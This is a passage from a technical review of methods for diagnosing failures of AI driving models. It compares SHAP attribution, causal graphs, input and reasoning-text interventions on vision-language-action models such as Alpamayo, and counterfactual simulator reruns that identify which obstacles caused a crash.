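Researchers can also give a network a known flaw and check whether an attribution method finds it, as Yamauchi and colleagues did with a square marker. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained small networks to distinguish dogs, ships and cars, after adding a colored patch to anywhere from 0% to 100% of the dog pictures. It then applied an attribution method not based on Shapley values to ship pictures with the same patch. As the patch became more common in training, a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

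*Hide and Seek* (2026) used planted shortcuts to test methods that attribute a classifier's output to recognizable concepts instead of pixels. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, its accuracy on normal images falls, and the scores of the real concepts should fall too. For one method, tested on photographs of faces, those scores instead tended to rise as accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.84). They jumped when the shortcut was at full strength because the method explains a surrogate model, whose weights had become arbitrarily large. Engineers who explain driving software through a surrogate run a similar risk, which may be greatest when the software is failing.

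SHAP has done well in some small tests with known faults. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applied it to a classifier that detects programming errors in neural networks. Across seven errors in network layers, the feature that identified the true cause ranked first in four cases and in the top five in six. With so few cases, the true rate of first-place rankings could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) examined two faults in a chemical process. SHAP ranked the correct measurement first for both, a stripper temperature and a reactor temperature.

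Both studies applied attribution to classifiers that recognize faults, and the inputs included the feature representing the true cause. After a real driving failure, investigators may have neither a classifier that recognizes the fault nor a recorded variable that represents it.

### A pilot on a vision-language-action model

Priyadershi and colleagues compared explanation methods with safety standards and also tested a VLA with known disturbances. They altered the camera images in 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and sensor occlusion. They applied each alteration at several severities, so every clip had one clean version and 39 altered ones, for a total of 79,840 rows of data. All four researchers work for NVIDIA, which also supplied the recordings and the VLA, and the results cover only this system.

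In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) describe how they produced similar disturbances in a companion study. They multiplied image brightness by 1.6 to imitate sun glare and by 0.4 to imitate a tunnel entrance, and simulated fog with a physical model of light scattering. They altered all camera views together but treated each frame independently, whereas real fog or glare changes gradually.

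The pilot computed SHAP values for a second model, not for the VLA itself. The researchers trained this model to predict how far a disturbance would move the VLA's trajectory, using features such as the severity of the disturbance, the shape of the trajectory and the type of scenario. Over ten random divisions of the clips into training and test sets, the model's R² averaged 0.119 (95% interval 0.100 to 0.139), so it accounted for only about 12% of the variation in trajectory deviation. Its most important feature overall was a general severity score that does not identify the type of disturbance.

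The researchers paid particular attention to "silent" failures, in which the end of the trajectory moved by more than one meter but the VLA's stated action, target and reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched silent failures. The paper doesn't give the total number of features, but there were probably at least 14, since there are seven types of disturbance and, in one example, seven other features ranked above the active one. With 14 or more features, a random ordering would place the active disturbance in the top five at most 36% of the time.

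SHAP therefore seems to have done better than chance, but that is a low standard because the second model's inputs included the severity of each disturbance. Anyone could have identified the active disturbance by finding the severity that was not zero. The 52.9% measures how often the second model's prediction relied heavily on that input, not how often SHAP would identify glare as the cause after a real drive, whose log does not record the severity of glare.

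In the example, the car approached a stop signal at low speed in artificially brightened images. The trajectory deviated by 32.37 m, more than twice the 14.76 m threshold for the worst quarter of cases. *Lost in Fog* combines the differences at all 64 points of the trajectory into one figure. If the pilot did the same, 32 m corresponds to a typical difference of about 4 m per point. Four of SHAP's top five features described the shape of the trajectory, and brightness ranked eighth. Since the brightening had changed the trajectory, the shape features may have been symptoms of the failure.

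### The causal model's failures

The researchers compared SHAP with a structural causal model, whose graph they estimated from the same data. The estimated graphs had 6.7 arrows on average, and six arrows appeared in all ten divisions of the data. With a strict threshold for statistical significance (0.01), the graph connected only brightness, darkness and noise to trajectory deviation, and fog, motion blur, rain and occlusion never appeared in it. Fog appeared at the more usual threshold of 0.05, but motion blur, rain and occlusion were still missing at 0.10.

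In the brightness example, the causal model's records included the type of disturbance, but its learned anomaly signal pointed to a later variable, a symptom of the disturbance. The VLA's statements provided a partial warning. In the quarter of altered rows with the largest deviations, at least one part of the statement changed in 48.4% of cases. The rate at which the stated action changed varied by type of disturbance, from 10.1% for motion blur to 21.0% for brightness.

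Comparing the clean and altered versions of each clip revealed an effect for all seven disturbances, but the causal model missed some of them. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute these misses to the model's statistical test, which lacked the power to detect the missed effects across all the rows. Those effects were smaller, and because each row contained only one type of disturbance, at least 92% of the entries in each missed type's severity column were zero.

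The simple comparison is a controlled experiment, although Priyadershi and colleagues call it a "correlational screen". They added the fog themselves and compared each foggy clip with the same clip without fog, so no confounder could explain the difference. The comparison therefore estimates an interventional effect of synthetic fog on this VLA's trajectories. It was the most successful method in the pilot, and it required neither Shapley values nor an estimated causal graph.

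The pilot also included a task closer to a real investigation, identifying the disturbance only from signals later in the process, such as the resulting trajectory. A trained classifier was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common disturbance.

### Attribution as a screening tool

Priyadershi and colleagues argue that SHAP can still help investigators decide what to examine first, as long as they do not treat its ranking as causal evidence. This is reasonable when there are many candidates and testing each one takes substantial resources. In the study of programming errors, an engineer who checked the top five features would have found the true cause in six of seven cases. The pilot supports the argument less well because its SHAP scores depended on recorded severities, and researchers who have these records from their own experiments can compare clean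 and altered clips directly.

The harm from a poor ranking also depends on whether investigators discard low-ranked candidates. Investigators who use the ranking only to order their tests lose time but can still find the cause. Testing only the top five candidates would have missed the active disturbance in 47% of the pilot's silent failures. Redundant causes are especially easy to discard because the credit is split among them, as the credit for braking is split among the ten radars.

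*UNMASK* (2026) uses a different kind of screen, which looks for suspicious behavior directly in existing data. The method tests whether text classifiers rely on misleading surface cues, such as a word that often accompanies a certain label. It takes examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often than it does when the cue is absent. If the increase is statistically significant, the cue moves on to a more demanding test with edited texts. Otherwise, the method drops the cue.

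Engineers could adapt this to driving. Suppose they suspect that a planner mistakes bridge shadows for obstacles. They could collect 500 recorded frames of clear road with a shadow and 5,000 without one. If the planner brakes in 6% of the first group and 2% of the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The shadows might still not be the cause, since roads often curve or narrow near bridges. To find out, the engineers would have to remove the shadows from the images and run the planner again.

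## Intervening on the inputs and stated reasoning of driving models

An engineer can intervene on a driving model by removing a shadow from an image, keeping everything else the same, rerunning the planner, and comparing the new trajectory with the old one. This gives the effect of one specific change, whereas a SHAP value averages the effects of many. The effects of different changes need not sum to any particular total.

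Interventions also suit trajectories, because the engineer can measure how far apart two whole paths are. A common measure is the average displacement, which is the mean distance between matching points:

D(a, a′) = (1/T) Σ ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖, summed over the T points of the paths a and a′.

Some driving models start each trajectory from random noise, so the runs with and without the intervention must use the same random numbers. Otherwise, the noise alone could change the trajectory.

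### Copying a correlate of the right action

Interventions are especially useful for models that learn by imitating human drivers, because such a model can predict the driver's actions from the wrong information. Suppose a stationary car in the recordings is still stationary half a second later 95% of the time. A model that repeats its last action would be right 95% of the time in these cases, but a car under its control would never move off when the light turned green. Researchers use the term causal confusion when a model relies on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings instead of on what makes the action right. They call the repetition of past actions the copycat problem.

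The car's own speed offers a similar shortcut. Cars mostly continue at about the same speed, so a planner that receives its recent speed can match recorded trajectories closely while making little use of its cameras. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models did surprisingly well on recorded drives using only the car's own motion. It also cites other work in which severely corrupting the images barely changed planners' output, while altering the speed input had a strong effect. Good accuracy on recordings cannot rule out the shortcut, because the shortcut improves that accuracy.

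*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li et al., 2024) reviews several remedies. One method trains a model that can drive according to many possible causal graphs and then uses interventions to find the right one. Another, ChauffeurNet, randomly hides the car's past motion during training so that the model learns to drive without it.

### Masking one input at a time

Li and colleagues tested their own end-to-end model in the CARLA driving simulator by setting one input at a time to zero. The driving score combines the percentage of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

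| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Lane-level route | 20.6 |
| Target point | 32.6 |
| Traffic-light states | 49.7 |
| Bird's-eye-view features from cameras and lidar | 51.7 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Earlier speeds | 93.9 |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 |

They conclude that the obstacle list, the map and the stop signs are insignificant for planning, as all three had similarly small effects. But the bird's-eye-view features also contain the obstacles, so the model may have used those instead of the list. Masking both sources would show whether the model needs the obstacle information at all.

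Masked inputs, like the impossible scenes in marginal SHAP, can be unlike anything in the model's training data. A bad trajectory may then reflect the unfamiliar input more than the missing information. This model's training randomly hid certain inputs, so it had some exposure to masking.

Replacing a value with another plausible one reduces this problem. When Li and colleagues fixed the speed input at 0 m/s, the car crept forward as if it were just starting. When they fixed it at 10 m/s, the car accelerated noticeably but still avoided obstacles. Changing a green light to red in the traffic-light input made the car brake before the stop line.

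Cercola and colleagues compared how much different inputs affect the trajectory produced by Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1. On 120 recorded clips, they removed the car's motion history, blanked the cameras, or swapped in different reasoning text. Removing the history shifted the trajectory along the road about ten times as far as blanking the cameras, and swapping the text had the smallest effect. On another 120 clips of unusual events such as work zones, the history still had about 12 times the effect of the cameras. The cameras had relatively more influence on steering.

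Even a good planner would show part of this gap. A car at 10 m/s covers 64 meters over the 6.4-second trajectory, so a planner that isn't given the car's speed can be wrong by tens of meters on an empty road. The cameras could still be decisive when the car has to brake, but braking is rare in ordinary driving, so researchers have to test the model in scenes that require it.

### Hazards that do not lead to enough braking

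Cercola and colleagues built such scenes in CARLA, each in two versions that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was 8 to 30 meters ahead in the car's lane. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of the trajectories ran into the space it occupied. The network may have failed to detect the obstacle, its trajectory generator may have been unable to brake adequately, or information about the obstacle may have had too little influence on the trajectory.

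To test the first possibility, the team trained a linear classifier on the network's internal visual representation to tell the two versions apart. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the classifier would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time. The information was available inside the network, but as the team acknowledges, this does not show that the planner used it. It also does not show that the network recognized the obstacle as stationary. In a second simulator, a similar classifier distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones.

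To test whether the generator could brake, the team intervened while it was producing the trajectory. The researchers added a correction to each step in which Alpamayo 1.5 refines its trajectory:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − ηₖ ∇E(xₖ).

Here xₖ is the unfinished trajectory, v is the network's own refinement, E is a penalty that increases as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point, and ηₖ sets the strength of the correction. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of trajectories that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was at 8 meters, where a car or truck left no room to stop. The generator can therefore produce the necessary braking, and about a quarter of the original failures were probably unavoidable.

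This leaves the third possibility, that the obstacle had too little influence. Most trajectories braked nearly to a stop when the obstacle was 8 meters away, so the model did respond to it, but too late.

The team also turned a stopped vehicle sideways at 8 meters. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 meters, in the wrong direction. In most of the trajectories at that distance, the car was already braking almost to a stop, so a more urgent text could change little. The result is therefore weak evidence that the text hardly affects braking.

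### Changing values inside the network

The correction in this experiment changes the trajectory but not the network's internal values, called activations. Engineers can also edit the activations. Li and colleagues randomly masked parts of their model's bird's-eye-view features as it drove. The car then hit obstacles, ran red lights and left the road more often, even when it received the relevant information as separate inputs. The planner evidently needs these features, but masking them at random does not correspond to any real change in the scene, so the test cannot show which part of their content mattered.

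Activation steering makes a more specific change by adding to the activations a vector meant to represent a concept, such as "pedestrian ahead" in a driving model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether steering recreates the internal state that a model enters naturally. In the two language models they tested, the effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural change, while steering of a natural size had little effect. Making a driving model brake this way would show that the steered activations can trigger braking, but not that the model enters the same state when it brakes for a real pedestrian.

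### Removing an object from the images

A simulator can delete an obstacle exactly, but in recorded drives researchers have to edit the images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed the object that a model's text gave as the reason for its maneuver. Software outlined the object in every frame and camera view and filled the space with plausible background. The team corrected the outlines by hand and discarded scenes where traces of the object remained, such as the red glow of a car's taillights.

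Three VLAs then processed the edited images. Their new texts no longer described the removed object as present, but their trajectories did not always match the texts. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original text said to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the edit, its text said to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same.

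One possible reason is that the researchers left the car's motion history unchanged. If the recorded driver had already slowed down or moved over for the truck, the history would still include that maneuver after the truck was removed. A model that relies heavily on this history might then continue the maneuver. The edited scene would also be unnatural, because the car would be reacting to a truck that was never there.

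### Rewriting the stated reasoning

According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the model's written reasoning, called its chain of causation, states a decision that NVIDIA intends to control the trajectory. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call such text functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that determines the action. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples and found that reinforcement learning had often brought the trajectory closer to the human driver's even where the text had stayed the same or become worse.

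Their strictest definition of faithfulness uses an intervention. For the final decision z in the text, it requires

P(a | do(z = z′), o) = P(a | z′),

where a is the action and o is everything the model observes. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right whatever the cameras show. Alpamayo's design does not guarantee this, because its trajectory decoder also draws on the images. Nor would it always be desirable, since any mistake in the text would steer the car. A more useful requirement is that changing the meaning of the text should change the trajectory in a corresponding way. Mere agreement between text and trajectory is not enough, because the images could produce both.

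*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that training models without the reasoning text made little difference to their planning scores, whereas training them without information about the car's motion and route lowered the scores sharply. The paper suggests that the text is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Manalu and colleagues point out that these experiments compare differently trained models, so they cannot show whether a given trained model's trajectory depends on its text.

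*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in recorded scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (−0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.5. A correlation across models also cannot show whether any one model's text influences its trajectory.

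A smaller experiment in the same paper tested this directly, using a scene in which the car is accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced each model's reasoning with five contradictory versions: a pedestrian is approaching the crosswalk, the light has turned red and the car must brake, the car should accelerate, it should turn left, and it should turn right. Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path for all five, even with its cameras and motion history masked. Another VLA, OpenREAD, did the same when it had camera images, but its paths diverged when the images were masked.

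Chembu and colleagues call the reasoning "ornamental", a broad conclusion to draw from one scene. The replacement text may never have reached Alpamayo's trajectory decoder, which would explain equally well why it had no effect under any mask.

Manalu and colleagues ran a larger test, with 349 recorded events for the Alpamayo models and AutoVLA and 799 scenes from another data set for ORION. They rewrote the decision in the text so that it was mistaken, negated it, or swapped in a decision from another scene. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

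Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original).

The table gives the average change in meters, with the effect of blanking the cameras for scale.

| Model | Mistaken | Negated | Swapped | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | < 0.01 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
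| ORION | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |

The meaning of the text clearly affects Alpamayo 1.5, since the three false versions moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. But blanking the cameras removes all visual input, so moving the path nearly a fifth as far by changing one sentence is not obviously a small effect.

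Deleting the text affected Alpamayo 1.5 barely more than paraphrasing it did, probably because the text usually repeats what the trajectory decoder already gets from the images. However, a false statement in the text can still change the trajectory.

These distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an empty road in CARLA. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 meters, text about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 meters, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 meters. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the method of insertion had no effect of its own. The effects could be smaller on real roads, because CARLA's images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo and may make it rely more on the text.

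Alpamayo R1 responded three to five times less strongly than version 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to version 1.5's reinforcement learning. But they also say that version 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

ORION's text agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, but the agreement was misleading because the text influenced the trajectory regardless of its meaning. When the researchers inserted a text that ORION had produced while braking, its planned distance over three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 meters. The same words in random order had almost the same effect (0.43 meters), and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 meters).

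Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited trajectories went in the stated direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases, compared with 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5. This is weaker evidence against Alpamayo than it seems, because some of its texts describe small nudges within the lane. A car that travels 64 meters around a bend with a radius of 500 meters ends up about 4 meters to one side just by following the road, so on a right-hand bend it could nudge left and still finish well to the right.

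### A changed explanation as a warning

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo R1 on clean and altered versions of 1,996 clips and compared the resulting text and trajectories. They altered the images with four levels of noise, two of brightness and two of fog. The text changed in 34% of the 15,968 comparisons. When it did, the trajectory moved by 21.8 meters on average, compared with 4.1 when the text stayed the same.

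These figures are the square root of the summed squared differences across all 64 trajectory points, so they correspond to typical differences of only about 2.7 and 0.5 meters per point. The researchers treat a combined deviation of 5 meters as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but it amounts to about 0.6 meters per point. The average error relative to the human driver's path increased by only 0.01 to 0.30 meters, depending on the alteration, so many of the changed trajectories must have been about as accurate as the originals.

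Used as an alarm, a change in the text detected 65% of the deviations above 5 meters and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, it detected 63% and gave a false alarm in 27% of the other cases.

Fog in the images can alter both the text and the trajectory, so the text can be a useful warning even if it doesn't affect the trajectory. Running wipers are a warning of a slippery road in the same way, since rain causes both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the relationship correlational. Forcing the text to stay the same in fog might remove the warning without improving the trajectory.

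Random numbers may account for part of the association. The researchers started each run from the same random seed, but Alpamayo draws random numbers both to choose its words and to start its trajectory. If both draws come from one sequence, a longer or shorter text would change the trajectory's starting noise, and therefore the path, regardless of the text's content. Experiments that insert a fixed text and keep the trajectory's random numbers the same avoid this problem.

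The researchers also suppressed the text, which raised the average error on clean images from 2.01 to 2.31 meters and increased the error under all eight alterations. Producing the text therefore seems to help this model. But they suppressed it by limiting the output to a single token (a word or part of one), which also reduces computation before the trajectory, so the benefit may not come from the text's meaning.

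A car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare it with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest watching for abrupt changes between successive texts instead, but they have not yet tested this.

### From a recording to a drive

Most of these experiments measure a single prediction on fixed images. On a real drive, the model plans repeatedly from new images, so a small effect can grow or disappear. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting the text about a stopped car while Alpamayo 1.5 drove in the simulator, the car was 20.1 meters behind its normal progress after 5.9 seconds. The text about accelerating had reliably lengthened single predictions but made no clear difference to the distance driven.

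A model can also look safer on recordings than it is. Cercola and colleagues found that another driving model, VaVAM, planned paths into obstacles much less often than Alpamayo 1.5 on recorded scenes. In a simulator, however, the two models collided equally often, and VaVAM left the drivable surface in most runs. Alpamayo's failure also persisted in the simulator. It hit the vehicle ahead in 13 of 24 scenes where that vehicle stopped and the car had to brake. With the correction from the braking experiment and the exact position of the vehicle ahead, it stopped in time in all 24.

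## Rerunning a failed drive with parts of the scene changed

A simulator can rerun a whole failed drive with something removed from the scene to test whether the car would still have crashed. This comes closer to answering the incident question than attribution does, because it examines the crash itself rather than one output of one model. Elimelech and colleagues developed the approach for their simulated car on an obstructed track. They assign each obstacle a variable, which is 1 if the obstacle stays and 0 if it is removed. The simulator reruns the drive with these settings, and a final variable records whether the same failure occurred. Engineers need to be able to run the neural controller, but they don't need to understand how it works.

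### Actual causes

An obstacle is a *but-for cause* of the crash if the car would not have crashed without it. This test fails in cases of preemption, where one cause prevents another from acting. In the earlier example of an emergency brake, the camera's miss caused the failure but was not a but-for cause, because the dead radar would have kept the car from braking anyway. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals in 1973, and doubts about how it handled preemption later led him to revise it substantially, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts.

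Halpern's definition has three conditions. A set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. X and the outcome both happened;
2. changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had;
3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the brake example, the second condition lets us hold fixed that no radar check failed, which makes the camera's miss a cause. But this works only if the model has a variable for the radar check. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* makes the same point with two people who throw rocks at a bottle. A model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish one rock arriving first from both arriving together.

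The obstacle model is just as sparse, since it has no variables for what happens between the switches and the crash. Any obstacle the engineer leaves alone already has its actual value, so holding it fixed adds nothing. An actual cause is then a minimal set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. Like SHAP, such a model cannot in general distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that a model that represented the order of events would be more accurate but would take much more computation.

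A rerun counts as the same failure only if the car crashes into the same obstacle. Suppose a car hits obstacle 2, but would have hit obstacle 4 farther along the track if obstacle 2 had been removed. If any crash counted, obstacle 2 would not be a but-for cause. Requiring the whole trajectory to stay the same would be too strict, because removing almost anything shifts the path slightly. The explanation leaves out any obstacle the car had not observed before it crashed, but these obstacles stay in the scene because the car may reach them in a rerun.

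### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

An engineer may want to reproduce a crash in order to study it or create similar test cases, or may want to find out what would have prevented it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation for each purpose. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that produces the same crash on an otherwise empty track. A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash.

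In one example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient explanation, and so do obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 still cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, so they form a necessary explanation, even though they could not cause the crash by themselves.

Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility* measures how close something is to being a but-for cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote was decisive, but any vote would have been decisive if five others had gone the other way, so each voter's responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. For an obstacle, the degree is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or zero if no necessary explanation does.

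To compare this with Shapley values, we treat the obstacles as players and set v(S) to 1 if the obstacles in S produce the crash and 0 otherwise. We assume that the two sufficient explanations are the only ones and that adding obstacles never undoes the crash. If the obstacles join in random order, obstacle 1 completes the crash only when 5 and 6 come before it and 3 comes after it. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders of these four obstacles, so its Shapley value is 1/12. Obstacle 3 has the same value, and obstacles 5 and 6 get 5/12 each.

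| Obstacle | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/12 | 1 |
| 6 | 5/12 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, removing obstacle 5 or obstacle 6 alone would also prevent the crash. Yaacov and colleagues consider removing obstacle 6 uninteresting, since the car cannot hit an obstacle that isn't there. If obstacle 5 is a bridge pillar, the only practical repair is to remove 1 and 3. The Shapley ranking makes this repair easy to miss, because it puts these two obstacles last among those with any credit and gives them a combined share of only 1/6, even though removing both prevents the crash. An engineer who tested them one at a time would see no effect from either removal.

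The responsibilities rank the obstacles in the same order. A responsibility of 1/2 at least means that removing the obstacle along with one other would be enough, but the engineer needs the necessary explanation itself to find out which other one.

The problem comes from reducing the results to one number per obstacle. The value function is not the cause, because every value of v is the result of a real intervention in the simulator. Suppose that in another scene any collision counts as the outcome, and that obstacle 5 alone, obstacle 6 alone, or obstacles 1 and 3 together would cause one. The Shapley values are again 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12. But removing 1 and 3 would not prevent a collision now, and the engineer would have to remove 5, 6 and one of the other two. Two scenes have the same Shapley values whenever the sufficient explanations of one are the necessary explanations of the other,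 provided that adding obstacles never undoes the crash. An engineer therefore cannot determine from Shapley values which of the two kinds of explanation a group of obstacles provides.

### The search

With 19 obstacles there are 524,288 subsets, and testing each one takes a simulation run. Yaacov and colleagues use estimated responsibilities to shorten the search for a necessary explanation:

1. Rerun the drive 50 times, removing a random group of the observed, movable obstacles each time.
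2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any group that contains a smaller successful one.
3. Give each obstacle a score of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
4. Starting from the original scene, remove the highest-scoring obstacle, then the top two, then the top three, until the outcome changes.
5. Search within the removed group for a smaller set that also works.

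The scores determine only the order of the search, so poor scores waste runs but do not produce a false explanation. The last step can take many runs, because if ten obstacles have been removed before the outcome changes, they have 1,024 subsets.

Elimelech and colleagues had earlier tested a similar search for sufficient explanations on 32 crashes. With 15 obstacles in the scene, an exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs. The guided search took 1,261 runs when it used 100 of them to estimate responsibilities, but only 399 when it used 200. Skipping the last step cut the 1,261 runs to 109, but increased the median explanation from 3 obstacles to 9.5.

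Yaacov and colleagues ran larger tests in two simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. They generated 100 crashes for each of 15 track configurations, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. The car had observed every obstacle, and the search could not remove the one the car hit. The exhaustive search tried removing single obstacles first, then pairs, then triples, and stopped at the first success. The table shows the number of runs in four of the 75 settings.

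| Setting | Exhaustive search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, short wide lane-shift track, 18 obstacles | 300 | 66 |
| LiteRacer, short narrow sinusoidal track, 19 obstacles | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| MetaDrive, mixed track, 18 obstacles | 2,047 | 1,607 |
| MetaDrive, curved track, 19 obstacles | 340 | 324 |

The guided search needed fewer runs in every setting. In total across the settings, it needed about 41% fewer runs in LiteRacer but only 19% fewer in MetaDrive, where the better ranking sometimes shortened the search by barely more than the 50 runs needed to produce it.

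Yaacov and colleagues state that the algorithm always finds a necessary explanation, because removing every obstacle should eliminate the crash. This does not hold when the struck obstacle cannot be removed, since the car might hit it even on an otherwise empty track. Removing the obstacles in an explanation also does not guarantee a safe drive, because the outcome counts as changed even if the car hits a different obstacle instead. An engineer who wants a repair must therefore also check that the car reached the end of the track.

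### Looking for a nearby drive without the crash

Other methods search directly for a similar scene in which the car succeeds. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) introduces DeCaF, which alters the input signals of a simulated system. DeCaF trains a model on passing and failing tests to predict the results of new ones, uses the predictions to choose promising changes, and replays each candidate in the simulator. The predictor learns correlations, though Ghazal and colleagues call it a causal model, so DeCaF needs the replay to establish that a change works.

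In one example, an adaptive cruise control system fails to stay at least 50 meters behind the vehicle ahead. DeCaF finds a version of the test that passes and infers a general condition for success, such as the lead vehicle's acceleration never falling below −0.5 in the first five seconds. This condition may help engineers define when the system is safe to use, but it does not repair the controller, which might also need to handle a lead vehicle that brakes harder.

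Yaacov and colleagues compared DeCaF with their own method and with random changes, allowing up to 400 simulation runs for each crash. Their method used a third of the runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. In LiteRacer, their method and random changes both avoided the original crash every time, so success there is weak evidence for either method. DeCaF failed in some LiteRacer cases. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but theirs had the highest success rate in every setting.

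The new method also produced scenes closer to the original in 74 of the 75 settings, counting only the crashes that all three methods avoided. For 19 obstacles on LiteRacer's short narrow sinusoidal track, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 for the new method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. On MetaDrive's curved track, the averages were 0.19, 0.21 and 0.36, so the gain over DeCaF was small. With fewer runs, the new method and DeCaF performed about equally well. Ghazal and colleagues designed DeCaF for signals such as throttle and brake, so its results on obstacle positions may not reflect how well it works on those signals.

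### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

A small shift in an obstacle's position may be enough to prevent a crash, but on-off switches cannot represent it. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, extended the method to continuous changes. An obstacle's responsibility becomes

1 / (1 + d),

where d is the size of the smallest change to the scene that prevents the crash and involves that obstacle. The engineer chooses how to measure d, for example as the straight-line distance between the old and new positions.

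In one of the paper's scenes, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1 under the earlier definition. When distances are included, the estimated responsibilities are 0.36 for obstacle 0, 0.38 for obstacle 5, 0.55 for obstacle 7, 0.90 for obstacle 8 and 0.66 for obstacle 9. Obstacle 8's score corresponds to a distance of 0.11, and obstacle 0's to a distance of 1.78. The three highest-scoring obstacles, 7, 8 and 9, form the scene's only sufficient explanation. Obstacles 0 and 5 have low scores but are still but-for causes.

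Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 cause the crash on an otherwise empty track, but removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents it, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Some of the other obstacles must therefore prevent the crash when obstacle 0 is absent, perhaps by making the car take a different path. So a sufficient explanation may not cause the crash when other obstacles are present. The assumption behind the Shapley calculation above, that added obstacles never prevent a crash, is also false in this scene.

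The new scores guided the search for sufficient explanations better than the old ones in scenes with 10 to 14 obstacles. The team also found every sufficient explanation for each crash and measured how early all the members of each explanation appeared in the ranking, on a scale where higher is better. In one LiteRacer setting, the old ranking scored 0.10 and the new one 0.45, but both scored 0.41 on MetaDrive's straight track with 10 obstacles.

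### Dividing responsibility among road users

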